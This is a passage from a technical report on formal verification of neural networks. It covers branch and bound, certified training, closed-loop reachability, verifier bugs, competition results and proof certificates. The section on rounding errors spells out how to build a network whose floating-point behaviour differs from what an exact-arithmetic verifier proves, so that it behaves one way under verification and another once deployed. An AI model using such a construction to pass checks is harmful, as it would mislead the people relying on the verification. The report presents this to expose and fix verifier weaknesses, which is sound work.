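The same method also detects empty cases, which contain no inputs. For example, a third ReLU with input −x₁ − 0.5 cannot be active together with ReLU(a) and ReLU(b), because those two together require x₁ ≥ 0. If a verifier assumes all three are active, it can add βa + βb + 2β(−x₁ − 0.5) to the upper bound, since none of the terms can be negative under that assumption. The sum is −β, so the bound falls without limit as β grows, which proves that the case is empty. CROWN alone cannot detect empty cases, so branch and bound with CROWN needs a further check to be complete.

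On 100 robustness problems for a small image classifier, an older verifier based on linear programming processed 1,021 cases on average in 2,368 seconds. With the same rule for choosing splits, β-CROWN processed about 510,000 cases in 226 seconds. Much of the speedup comes from running many cases at once on a graphics processor, which is hard to do with linear programming.

### Choosing what to split

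The order of the splits greatly affects the number of cases, but not the final answer. A common rule, BaBSR, estimates how much each possible split would improve the bound and picks the split with the highest estimate. Filtered Smart Branching takes the few best candidates from that estimate, computes the actual bounds for each and chooses among them. In the experiment above, Wang and colleagues found that this cut the average number of cases from about 510,000 to 208,000 and nearly halved the time.

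Other rules use the shape of the relaxation. NeVer2, a verifier that Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) describe in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, prioritizes unstable neurons in early layers or those with the largest triangle. A triangle has area |l|u/2, which is 2 for both ReLUs in the example, so they would tie under this rule.

A verifier can also split the inputs. Dividing the square at x₁ = 0 settles the left half, where the relaxation gives a bound of 4/3. The right half gives 8/3, which is too high, but dividing it at x₂ = 0 gives two squares with a bound of exactly 2.5, so this proof also takes three cases. Proving that y is at most 2.01 still takes three cases when the verifier splits on the ReLUs, but input splitting has to continue until the squares at the corners (1, 1) and (1, −1) are 1/64 wide, because each contains part of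 a diagonal.

Input splitting suits networks with few inputs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that PyRAT splits on inputs for small problems and on neurons for larger ReLU networks. The same year, α,β-CROWN added a method that discards parts of a case already known to be safe. On one kind of control problem, the method more than halved the problem size and running time.

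### Mixed-integer programming

The verifier can also hand the splitting to a general optimizer. For each unstable ReLU with input z and output r, it adds a variable d that must be 0 or 1, along with the constraints

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ ud, and r ≤ z − l(1 − d).

These constraints force r = z when d = 1, with the ReLU active, and r = 0 when d = 0. The optimizer finds the exact maximum of y over the inputs and both values of every d.

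Such optimizers also use branch and bound. They begin by letting d take any value from 0 to 1, which gives the same triangle as before, and then fix one d after another. Tighter bounds l and u make the triangles smaller and save many splits. α,β-CROWN therefore computes tight bounds itself before it passes a problem to the optimizer, which it does only for smaller networks.

### What "complete" promises

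Each split on an unstable ReLU makes it stable, and a network has only finitely many ReLUs. Repeated splitting therefore eventually makes every case linear and its bound exact, so a complete verifier always reaches "holds" or "violated", apart from rounding errors. This guarantee covers ReLU networks and other piecewise linear networks. Networks with smooth activations such as the sigmoid can't be divided into finitely many linear cases. α,β-CROWN can split those too, but the splitting may never end.

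The guarantee does not limit how long verification takes. Suppose time runs out in the example after the first split. The verifier has proved that y is at most 2 where a ≤ 0 and at most 3 elsewhere. It can soundly report that y never exceeds 3, which may be useful, but it can only return "unknown" for the limit of 2.5. Settling the open case might take one more split or, in a large network, millions more, and the verifier usually cannot predict how many.

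### What makes a network hard to verify

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 specifications for VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but left 40 of 200 problems unsolved on classifiers with at most 3.8 million. The α,β-CROWN team had compiled those 200 problems and excluded any that CROWN alone could prove. Three other factors affect difficulty more than size does.

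One is the number of unstable neurons. A tool called ReluSplitter makes this visible by rewriting a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. For example, if a neuron's input z always lies between 1 and 3, the neuron is stable, but a programmer could replace it with

2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z).

This always equals z, so it does not change whether the specification holds. But both of its ReLUs are unstable, which makes more work for the verifier.

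The number of inputs limits how many combinations of active and inactive ReLUs can occur. Each neuron in the first layer cuts the input space with a flat boundary. With two inputs, the boundaries are lines, and n lines cut a plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 regions. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so the 50 neurons in its first layer allow at most about 2.4 million combinations. With 50 or more inputs, all 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) combinations may be possible.

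The size of the input set often has the clearest effect, because a smaller set leaves fewer neurons unstable. Guy Katz and colleagues checked local robustness around one point of an ACAS Xu network at five distances, and the property held at all of them:

| Distance | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | 6 | 221 | 1,331 | 4,344 | 14,560 |

A tenfold increase in distance made the proof about 2,400 times slower. But a larger set can make the problem easier if it contains a counterexample. At another point, Reluplex took 609 seconds to prove robustness at distance 0.025, but only 24 seconds to find a counterexample at 0.05.

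The two-neuron network shows the same effect. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) bounds this network with both inputs between 0 and 1. On this smaller square, a is never negative, so only ReLU(b) needs an approximation. The paper uses *zonotopes*, sets defined by a centre and a list of directions in which a point may move by a limited amount. Each unstable ReLU adds one direction. The paper's calculation gives an upper bound of 3, but it leaves twice as much room around ReLU(b) as necessary. The tightest zonotope of this type gives 2.5, which proves the original specification on that square without a split.

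*Global robustness* is even harder to verify than local robustness because it concerns every pair of nearby inputs, not just the inputs near one point, so a verifier has to analyze two copies of the network at once. Athavale and colleagues report that the best earlier method for their version of the property handled networks with 15 ReLUs. Their method handles up to 500 ReLUs, while tools for local robustness handle thousands.

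### Training networks that are easier to verify

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. *Certified training* reduces an upper bound on the error over a set of altered versions of each training example, rather than just the error on the example itself, usually using interval bounds. This favours weights that make quickly computed bounds tight and leave fewer neurons unstable.

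Training on the interval bound also reduces accuracy. In the two-neuron network, the bound is 4 although the output never exceeds 2, so this training would penalise the network for outputs it cannot produce. Avoiding the penalty may mean giving up weights that help the network classify correctly. Many methods therefore train on both the interval bound and the error on altered examples that an attack finds.

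Ladner and colleagues list six image classifiers trained in this way. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves local robustness. The distance is the largest change to any colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Images | Distance | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 2/255 | normal | 83.5% | 66.0% |
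| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | normal | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 1/255 | normal | 41.2% | 27.8% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% |

Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Obtaining a guarantee at distance 8/255 therefore means losing more than 30 percentage points of standard accuracy, and the guarantee still covers only about a third of the images.

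Part of this loss of accuracy comes from poor settings. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) reports that better settings raised standard accuracy from 30.6% to 42.1% and certified accuracy from 21.0% to 27.4% in one case. New methods bring smaller gains. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) introduces CC-Dist, which trains a network to imitate another that resists attacks but is hard to verify. On one benchmark, it added 1.8 points to standard accuracy and 0.9 to certified accuracy, in line with the best earlier advances. The best results for CIFAR-10 at distance 8/255 come from a different approach, which limits how fast the network's output can change.

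The trade-off remains after these improvements. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) compares CC-Dist with a newer method, AD-CERT, under controlled conditions. CC-Dist had 1.7 points more standard accuracy than AD-CERT on average, and 3.5 points less certified accuracy.

Certified accuracy also depends on the verifier. The wide CIFAR-10 network at distance 2/255 has the higher standard accuracy of the two but the lower certified accuracy, and α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 14% of its test images. The network may well be robust on some of those images, in which case its true robust accuracy is higher than its certified accuracy.

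## From a proved network to a safe system

A proof about a network usually covers a single call, with one input and one output. But when a network controls a system, each output affects the next input. Suppose a car is x metres to the right of the centre of its lane, and a network chooses its sideways movement u over the next second, so that xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + u. A verifier might prove that the network always steers back towards the centre. A network that computes u = −2.5x meets this specification on every call, but each correction is so large that the car ends up on the other side of the centre, 1.5 times as far away. A car that starts 0.4 metres to the right will be 0.6 metres to the left after one second, then 0.9 to the right, 1.35 to the left and 2.03 to the right.

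Proofs about single advisories from the ACAS Xu networks have the same limit, so they could not rule out the collisions that Bak and Tran found.

### Closed-loop reachability

To prove that the car stays in its lane, a verifier has to include the car. *Closed-loop reachability* follows every possible run at once:

1. Enclose all allowed starting states in a set.
2. Compute a set that contains every output the network can give for those states, for example with bound propagation.
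3. Use the equations of motion to compute a set that contains every state the system can pass through before the next call to the network.
4. Take the states at the moment of that call as the new starting set, and return to step 2 until the time window ends.

If none of these sets touches the unsafe set, the specification holds for the whole window. If one does, the result is "unknown" until the verifier finds an actual run that fails.

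Each round starts from the set that the previous round produced, including any excess. Take a gentler controller, u = −0.5x, which halves the car's distance from the centre every second. If the car starts within 1 metre of the centre, u lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Simple interval arithmetic adds the two ranges and puts x between −1.5 and 1.5 after one second. This ignores the fact that u always has the opposite sign to x. The error then multiplies:

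| Seconds | True range of x | Range from intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 | ±1 |
| 1 | ±0.5 | ±1.5 |
| 2 | ±0.25 | ±2.25 |
| 5 | ±0.03 | ±7.6 |
| 10 | ±0.001 | ±57.7 |

If the car is allowed to drift up to 2 metres from the centre, the result is "unknown" after two seconds, although the car never gets further than 1 metre away.

Splitting the starting set helps, because a narrower piece has less excess to multiply. In this example, 29 equal pieces are enough to prove the limit for ten seconds. But if four state variables each needed 29 pieces, there would be about 707,000 boxes to check.

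A better remedy is to record how the network's output depends on the state. Given u = −0.5x, a verifier computes the true range at every step. For a real network, the verifier would have only an approximation, say u = −0.5x to within 0.1. If it also tracks how earlier errors carry over, the computed range shrinks from ±1 to ±0.6, ±0.4 and ±0.3, and approaches ±0.2. The excess over the true range stays small here because the controller shrinks deviations, but it would keep growing in a system that amplifies them.

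### Twelve control problems

A yearly competition tests tools that do this, at the same workshop as the falsification competition. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve problems and four tools. CROWN-Reach combines the bounds of α,β-CROWN with *Taylor models*, which describe the current state as a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval for the error. JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the equations of motion and zonotopes for the network. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, a curved version of zonotopes, and immrax uses intervals and polytopes.

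| Problem | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | keep a safe distance for 5 s while the car ahead brakes | holds |
| Cart with a rotating weight | stay within limits for 20 s, or reach a target within 5 s | holds for all three controllers |
| Unicycle model of a car | reach a target within 10 s | holds |
| Vertical collision avoidance | keep 100 feet of vertical separation for 10 s | depends on the starting descent rate |
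| Single pendulum | keep the angle within limits from 0.5 to 1 s | holds, but see below |
| Double pendulum | stay within limits for 0.4 or 1 s | holds for one controller, violated for the other |
| Airplane | stay within limits for 2 s | violated |
| Attitude control | avoid an unsafe set for 3 s | holds |
| Quadrotor | settle at a set height within 5 s | holds |
| Robot navigation | avoid an obstacle and reach a goal after 6 s | holds for both controllers |
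| Cart-pole | balance a pole almost exactly upright from 8 to 10 s | holds for a smaller starting set |
| Spacecraft docking | obey a speed limit that depends on distance for 40 s | unknown |

The four tools proved the cruise-control requirement in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds, but other proofs took much longer. CORA proved the quadrotor requirement in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach could prove it only after shrinking every starting range to a hundredth of its width.

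The cart-pole controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a proof covering ten seconds of motion needs 500 steps, and each step can add over-approximation. CORA completed the proof only for starting ranges 40% as wide as required. With four state variables, those ranges cover 2.6% of the required set's volume.

No tool solved the docking problem as posed. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failure to its specification, the only nonlinear one in the competition. Growth in the reachable sets also seems to have contributed, because CORA's sets expanded explosively even though its simulated runs looked stable. JuliaReach completed the proof only after halving the range of starting speeds.

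Training can also make these proofs easier. On the robot navigation problem, CORA needed 412 seconds for a controller trained in the standard way and 2.3 seconds for one trained on whole sets of states.

The controllers are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Progress on these problems has also been slow. In 2026 the same tools proved and refuted essentially the same requirements as in 2025. The main improvement was speed. A rewrite of JuliaReach's libraries cut one double-pendulum proof from 40 minutes to 14.

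In continuous time, a violation found by simulation also needs to be confirmed, because ordinary simulation has numerical errors. CORA first searches for failures with random simulations. If it finds one, it repeats that run with reachability analysis, which encloses the true path, to confirm the failure.

### What a closed-loop result covers

The collision-avoidance problem shows how much depends on the specification. An intruder flies 129 to 133 feet below an aircraft that is descending towards it at one of four rates. Every second, one of nine networks issues a vertical advisory, and the pilot chooses an acceleration that the advisory allows. The vertical separation must stay above 100 feet for ten seconds.

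The tools simplified the pilot. They assumed that the pilot always picks the middle acceleration or always the one that brings the aircraft closer together:

| Starting descent rate | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 feet per second | holds | holds |
| 22.5 | holds | violated |
| 25.5 | violated | violated |
| 28.5 | violated | violated |

The proofs therefore do not cover a pilot who mixes the choices, as the full specification allows.

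No advisory could have prevented the violations at the two fastest descent rates, so they do not reveal a fault in the networks. The strongest upward acceleration in the model is a third of gravity, or about 10.7 feet per second squared. An aircraft that starts 133 feet above the intruder, descending at 28.5 feet per second, and immediately pulls up this hard is only 97 feet above it after two seconds. One that starts 129 feet above, descending at 25.5 feet per second, also falls just short of the required separation. These violations are not near mid-air collisions, because the aircraft stay separated horizontally for 25 seconds.

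The model of the controller matters as much. Most tools assume the network acts at fixed intervals and its output stays constant in between, but immrax assumes the network reacts continuously. Under that assumption, the single-pendulum controller violates its requirement, although the other three tools proved that the requirement holds. Both results can be correct because they concern different systems. The competition report contradicts itself on attitude control. Its table lists a violation found by immrax, but its text says immrax proved the requirement.

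The equations of motion are assumptions too. The airplane model sets the aircraft's mass, moments of inertia and gravity all to 1, and treats the aerodynamic forces as part of the controls. The cruise-control proof covers two cars that start 79 to 100 metres apart, each with a speed known to within 0.2 metres per second. It does not apply beyond five seconds or to harder braking than the model assumes.

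Some verifiers replace continuous motion with discrete time steps. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which applies branch and bound to whole feedback systems, converts nine of the competition's problems using forward Euler integration, which treats every rate of change as constant during a step. A car braking from 20 metres per second at 8 metres per second squared travels 1.96 metres in the first 0.1 seconds, but a single step of this length gives 2 metres. A proof about the stepped model does not account for this error or cover the states between steps.

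Engineers can allow for errors in a model by adding a bounded disturbance to its equations. In the unicycle problem, the disturbance is at most 0.0001. The proof then covers every real vehicle that differs from the model by no more than that bound. Engineers have to take measurements to find out whether a real vehicle meets this condition. A larger bound makes the reachable sets grow faster.

### Controllers that use cameras

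For a controller that takes in five numbers, the allowed inputs are a range for each number. A camera image may contain many thousands of numbers, and nobody has a formula that picks out the combinations that show a runway. Local robustness does not solve this problem, because it covers only small changes to the pixels of one image, and a shadow across the runway changes many pixels by a large amount.

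Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) tried to get around this in *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. Their controller steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. They trained a generative adversarial network, a type of image generator, to turn the aircraft's position and heading into a plausible image of the runway. A few extra inputs account for other variation between images. They connected the generator's output to the controller's input. The combined network turns a few numbers into a steering command, so existing closed-loop tools can analyse it. They used this method to prove that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and guides it towards the centre.

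The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. If the generator never produces a wet runway or a parked vehicle, the proof does not limit what the controller does when one appears. Katz, Corso and colleagues therefore measured *recall*, the share of real images that the generator can approximate. They measured it on a sample, so the guarantee for the real aircraft is partly statistical. If a generator produces images that no camera would record, the analysis can also find violations that never happen in practice.

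Verifiers can handle some kinds of image generators. Ladner and colleagues list 21 competition problems on conditional generative adversarial networks, and α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled 20 of them.

### Rounding errors

Even if the specification is right and the proof is correct, the verified network may differ slightly from the one that runs. Most verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, while computers round after almost every operation.

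Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of the SoftSign function, x / (|x| + 1). Its exact value never decreases as x grows, but its computed value sometimes does in standard 32-bit arithmetic. At x = 15 the result is 0.9375, and at x = 15.00000286 it is 0.93749994. The computer rounds |x| + 1, and at the second point it rounds up enough to outweigh the increase in x.

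An attacker can make such errors much larger. Take an input x between 0 and 1 and two ReLUs:

r = ReLU(x + 2²⁴), s = ReLU(2²⁴ − r + x).

In exact arithmetic, s is always zero. But just above 2²⁴, 32-bit floating-point numbers can represent only even whole numbers, so for x = 0.5, r rounds to 2²⁴ and s is 0.5. Adding 100 × s to a network's output therefore leaves every exact-arithmetic proof about the network valid, but raises the output computed at x = 0.5 by 50.

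The result also depends on the order of the additions. If the computer works out x − r first, it rounds again and s is zero. *No Soundness in the Real World* describes networks built to exploit such differences, so that they behave one way during verification and another once deployed, and reports that all the verifiers tested were vulnerable.

Floating-point error can also invalidate guarantees for ordinary networks. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Jia and Rinard used a search to find inputs on which a trained network violates a robustness guarantee from a complete verifier.

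A verifier can round its bounds outwards so that rounding errors in its calculations never make them too tight. Kaulen and colleagues report that PyRAT's developers describe their tool as sound for floating-point numbers. But outward rounding alone covers only the verifier's rounding errors. To cover the deployed network, the bounds must also allow for rounding errors on the computer that runs it, whatever order that computer adds numbers in.

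The most direct approach is to verify the program itself. Manino and colleagues wrote 912 small C programs, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. They knew in advance whether each program met its requirement, because they had either built it that way or tried every input. They then ran eight general-purpose software verifiers. On average, these tools gave the correct answer for 11% of the programs, gave a wrong one for 3%, and reached no verdict on the rest, so about one in five of their definite answers was wrong. The tools could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time, and giving them explicit code for functions such as the hyperbolic tangent barely helped.

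Verifying the code would close the gap between the proof and the program, but it is currently practical only for fragments of a network. However, most of the tools did much better in 2024 than in 2023, after the release of an earlier version of this benchmark.

### Planted counterexamples

A verifier is a program, so it can also have bugs. A false "holds" is hard to notice if nobody knows of a counterexample.

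Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, solved this by training networks with counterexamples that they had planted themselves. For each of 26 small networks, they drew 20 random inputs with random labels and chose a region around each input. In ten of the regions they picked a point near a corner and assigned it the wrong class. Training then had two goals:

- At each planted point, the wrong class should score slightly higher than the right one. The training stopped pushing once the lead reached 0.01, because a larger lead made the point easier to find.
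- Everywhere else in the regions, the network should be correct. At every stage, an attack searched for misclassified points, and the network learned to classify them correctly.

The goals conflict, and fixing the latest errors often brought back old ones, so Zhou and colleagues trained on the attack's findings from the last 300 rounds together. Training only on the latest findings hid no counterexamples in any of the four settings they compared.

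Afterwards they attacked the networks much harder, with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each and a second suite of attacks. Of the 260 planted points, 206 remained hidden counterexamples. In two networks they measured, these points lay on average less than 0.001 from correctly classified inputs, so training had created the kind of narrow spike that a million tests can miss.

Zhou and colleagues then ran four verifiers on the 206 problems, where "holds" is always wrong:

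| Verifier | False proofs |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | 10 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 7 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | 10 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 4 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 |

All the false proofs by α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT involved average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of an image with its mean. Both tools compute bounds with the same library, which was written for windows that don't overlap and gave wrong bounds without warning when they did. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Agreement between the two tools would not have shown that a proof was correct, because both relied on this library. Marabou's errors occurred on a network with smooth activations and on vision transformers. Marabou's developers suspected its connection to an outside optimizer but did not find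 the cause.

The two zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because a verifier that completes no proofs cannot produce a false one. Neither tool supported the transformers, and neither proved any of the ordinary problems on the networks with average pooling.

The test can also miss serious bugs. Zhou and colleagues deliberately made α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT skip a random share of the cases in branch and bound. On the four networks they tried, neither tool produced a false proof until it skipped at least 38% of new cases in each round, so a verifier with a smaller fault of this kind could pass the test.

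### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues counted the wrong answers of all 13 tools in the main part of the 2026 competition:

| Tool | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 254 | 955 |

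The other five tools had no recorded errors. One of them, Vibecheck, came second overall. Its developers call it "vibe-coded", meaning an AI wrote the code.

These totals combine false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples, which are far less dangerous. The results for each set of problems sometimes separate the two. Agate's errors look mostly like missing counterexamples. In the set on the remaining life of aircraft equipment, 45 specifications hold and 17 do not. Agate proved none of the 45 and received 17 penalties. If it had been producing false proofs, it should also have answered "holds" for some of the 45, and those answers would have counted as correct. Agate never supplied a counterexample that the organisers accepted in the whole main part.

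The totals do not show which kind of error NeuralSAT made. It made 86 of its 94 errors on one set of problems about text classifiers. At least 58 of those were on specifications with a known counterexample, where either kind of error is possible. Its other eight errors came from a set based on SoundnessBench, as did the only error by α,β-CROWN.

The count also leaves out false proofs that no other tool exposed. Zhou and colleagues recall that in 2023 Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a set of vision transformer problems. No tool found a counterexample, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound. The 2026 results on vision transformers look similar, with ACT reporting 200 proofs out of 200, α,β-CROWN reporting 123, and no tool finding a counterexample. ACT may have a better method for these networks. But it proved only 35 specifications on a set of image classifiers where α,β-CROWN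 proved 127, so its 200 proofs deserve an independent check.

### Proof certificates

The main remedy is for a verifier to write down its proof in a form that a much simpler program can check. Users then have to trust only the checker. The two-neuron network from the previous section shows what such a *certificate* could contain. Its output is y = ReLU(a) + ReLU(b), with a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂, and the specification is that y never exceeds 2.5. The certificate lists the three cases and, for each, some inequalities and the numbers to multiply them by:

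| Case | Inequalities and multipliers | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| a ≤ 0 | 1 × (y ≤ b/2 + 1), ½ × (x₁ ≤ 1), ½ × (−x₂ ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |
| a ≥ 0, b ≤ 0 | 1 × (y ≤ x₁ + x₂), 1 × (x₁ ≤ 1), 1 × (x₂ ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |
| a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0 | 1 × (y ≤ 2x₁), 2 × (x₁ ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |

The checker confirms that the cases cover every input, that each inequality is true in its case, and that the sums are correct. It needs no rule for choosing splits, no optimizer and no graphics processor, and it can use exact fractions. Rounding errors in the multipliers don't make an inequality invalid, because any nonnegative multipliers give a valid one.

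Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) used it in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* to add certificates to Marabou. On collision-avoidance networks, their method produced a certificate in almost all cases and added little to the running time.

The overhead may not stay this low for the fastest verifiers, because a certificate needs an entry for every case that branch and bound closes. β-CROWN processed about 510,000 cases per problem in one of the experiments described earlier. If each case needed 1,000 multipliers of 8 bytes, one certificate would be about 4 gigabytes, and the checker would have to process all of it. Zhou and colleagues add that this method can check only one verifier.

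A certificate also depends on the earlier assumptions. In the rounding example, it would confirm that s is always zero, because that is true in exact arithmetic. The competition does not yet require certificates, but Ladner and colleagues name requiring them as a long-term goal.

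## Results and costs of search and proof on the same problems

VNN-COMP, the neural network verification competition, awards points for both counterexamples and proofs, so its results can be used to compare how hard it is to find failures with how hard it is to prove that none exist. The falsification competition doesn't allow this comparison because it counts only the failures that tools find.

The regular track in 2026 had 3,373 problems in 24 sets, on 467 networks. The people who proposed each set also chose its time limits, such as 20 seconds for a sentence-classification problem and eight minutes for a traffic-sign problem. A tool that used every limit in full would have run for 132 hours. Tools got no extra credit for answering quickly. Ladner and colleagues ran all the tools on rented computers of equal cost, and each team could choose a computer with more processor cores or one with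 a graphics processor.

A tool's score on a set of problems is its points as a percentage of the best tool's points, so a set of 45 traffic-sign problems counts as much as a set of 1,080 problems about sentences. α,β-CROWN won with a total score of 2,344 out of a possible 2,400.

### The winner and a simple baseline

Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered a deliberately basic tool called SuperSimple. It runs a gradient attack, and if that fails, it computes CROWN and then α-CROWN bounds for the whole input set. It never splits a problem into cases, and it ran without a graphics processor. This table compares it with α,β-CROWN on some of the sets and in total:

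| Problem set | Counterexamples: SuperSimple | α,β-CROWN | Proofs: SuperSimple | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 662 | 662 | 161 | 418 |
| ACAS Xu | 38 | 47 | 54 | 139 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 33 | 33 | 0 | 127 |
| Certifiably trained classifiers | 11 | 11 | 0 | 27 |
| Malware classifiers | 29 | 29 | 120 | 121 |
| SoundnessBench | 0 | 45 | 11 | 14 |
| All 24 sets | 1,007 | 1,182 | 544 | 1,982 |

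SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. This suggests that search takes little computation where failures exist, and that proof takes much more. A few gradient steps often lead to a counterexample, whereas a proof may take thousands of splits.

α,β-CROWN also found counterexamples faster than it completed proofs. On the CIFAR-100 networks, it typically took about one second to find a counterexample and about 20 seconds to complete a proof. On ACAS Xu, most counterexamples took less than half a second and most proofs took about two seconds.

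The exact percentages depend on which problems one counts. SuperSimple has no results on eight of the sets. On the other 16, it found 93% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN and 34% as many proofs. The sentence classifiers account for more than half of all the counterexamples, and without them the overall figures fall to 66% and 24%.

The results also depend on how the problems were chosen. The CIFAR-100 set contains no problems that CROWN alone could prove, which helps explain why SuperSimple proved none of them. Other sets were chosen to be hard for search. For example, the proposers of a set on networks that predict power flows in electricity grids adjusted the problems to withstand a simple gradient attack. SuperSimple found no counterexamples in that set, while α,β-CROWN found six.

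The true answers to some problems are unknown. α,β-CROWN failed to give a correct answer on 209 of the problems in the full set. If all 209 had counterexamples, SuperSimple would have found about 72% of the counterexamples that exist.

In some sets, counterexamples are hard to find. SuperSimple proved 11 of the 14 specifications that α,β-CROWN proved on SoundnessBench, but its attack found none of the planted counterexamples. The traffic-sign networks are also difficult for gradient attacks, because these networks round many internal values to +1 or −1. A small change in the input usually leaves the rounded values unchanged, so the gradient gives no direction. α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples there, Vibecheck found 22, PyRAT found one, and the other tools found none. Failures this hard to find may also exist in sets where no tool found a counterexample, and the competition's figures would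 not show them.

### Verdicts from sampled outputs

SobolBox, by Sarthak Das of the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, searches using only the network's inputs and outputs. It spreads test points over the input set with a Sobol sequence, which leaves fewer large gaps than random sampling. It then searches from the most promising points for the network's highest and lowest outputs. It reports a counterexample if it finds a violation, and "holds" if the range of outputs it found excludes one.

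That verdict is not a proof, because the range may leave out outputs that the search never reached. For example, the output of the two-neuron network from earlier can reach 2, but if the highest output found were 1.98, SobolBox would report that the output never exceeds 1.99. Das describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound", which in this report's terms means "unknown".

SobolBox's "holds" verdicts were mostly right. The competition credited it with 204 correct ones, and α,β-CROWN proved at least 203 of those specifications. All but one of the 204 were for networks with at most five inputs, where a few thousand points can cover the input set fairly densely. SobolBox also received penalties on two image-generator problems for which other tools had counterexamples. Those penalties exceeded the points it had earned on the whole set.

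Even finding failures became difficult with more inputs. On the sentence classifiers, which have 30 inputs, SobolBox found 203 counterexamples, while SuperSimple's gradient attack found 662. Both tools ran on the same type of computer, so much of this gap probably comes from SuperSimple's access to the gradient.

### What proofs cost

Proofs can take a lot of computing time even for networks trained to make them easier. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of the six certifiably trained classifiers described earlier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 problems, 2,994 (5%) timed out. Those attempts alone would take about 35 days if run one after another, without solving any of the problems.

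Within a single network, allowing larger changes to each image often causes more timeouts, but the pattern was reversed across the CIFAR-10 networks. Verification timed out on 6.6% and 14.3% of images for the two networks trained for changes of up to 2/255, and on only 1.3% for each of the two trained for changes of up to 8/255. Training for larger changes probably forces a network into a simpler form with tighter bounds. It also lowers accuracy, which leaves fewer images to verify because those the network already misclassifies need no proof.

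The 5% depends on the networks, the size of the change and the time limit, so it is not a general failure rate for verifiers. For the competition, Kaulen chose 60 of these problems, mostly ones that had taken over 100 seconds or timed out. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of them.

The size of the input set also matters when reading claims about large networks:

| Networks | Parameters | What may change | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
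|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 138 million | from one pixel to all 150,528 input values | 18 of 18 |
| Two-level lattice networks | up to 67 million | two inputs, each from −2 to 2 | 32 of 32 |
| Indoor object recognition | 0.5 to 7.4 million | the camera's position or angle, very slightly | 99 of 100 |
| Vision transformers | about 70,000 | every colour value, by up to 1/255 | 123 of 200 |

VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but if only one pixel may change, few of its neurons are likely to be unstable. The object-recognition problems allow camera movements of, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre. A proof for such a small movement is little evidence of how the network would perform on a robot that drives around a room.

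The transformer set is also harder because its proposers deliberately removed most problems that a quick attack or proof could settle. A verifier can process a network with 138 million parameters, but this does not mean that verifiers can prove broad requirements about a network of that size.

### Attack first, prove afterwards

Many verifiers begin with a search because it takes less time than a proof. If the specification is violated, an attack may settle the problem in a second, whereas bounds cannot prove a false specification. If the attack fails, the verifier has lost little time. SuperSimple's attack alone settled 30% of the regular track.

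According to Kaulen and colleagues, NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, first simulates a fixed number of inputs. If none of them is a counterexample, it computes a rough enclosure of the outputs, then a tighter one, and attempts an exact calculation only if both are inconclusive. Agate instead runs its attack and its proof attempt in parallel, which avoids having to choose how long to search before attempting a proof.

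### Search inside branch and bound

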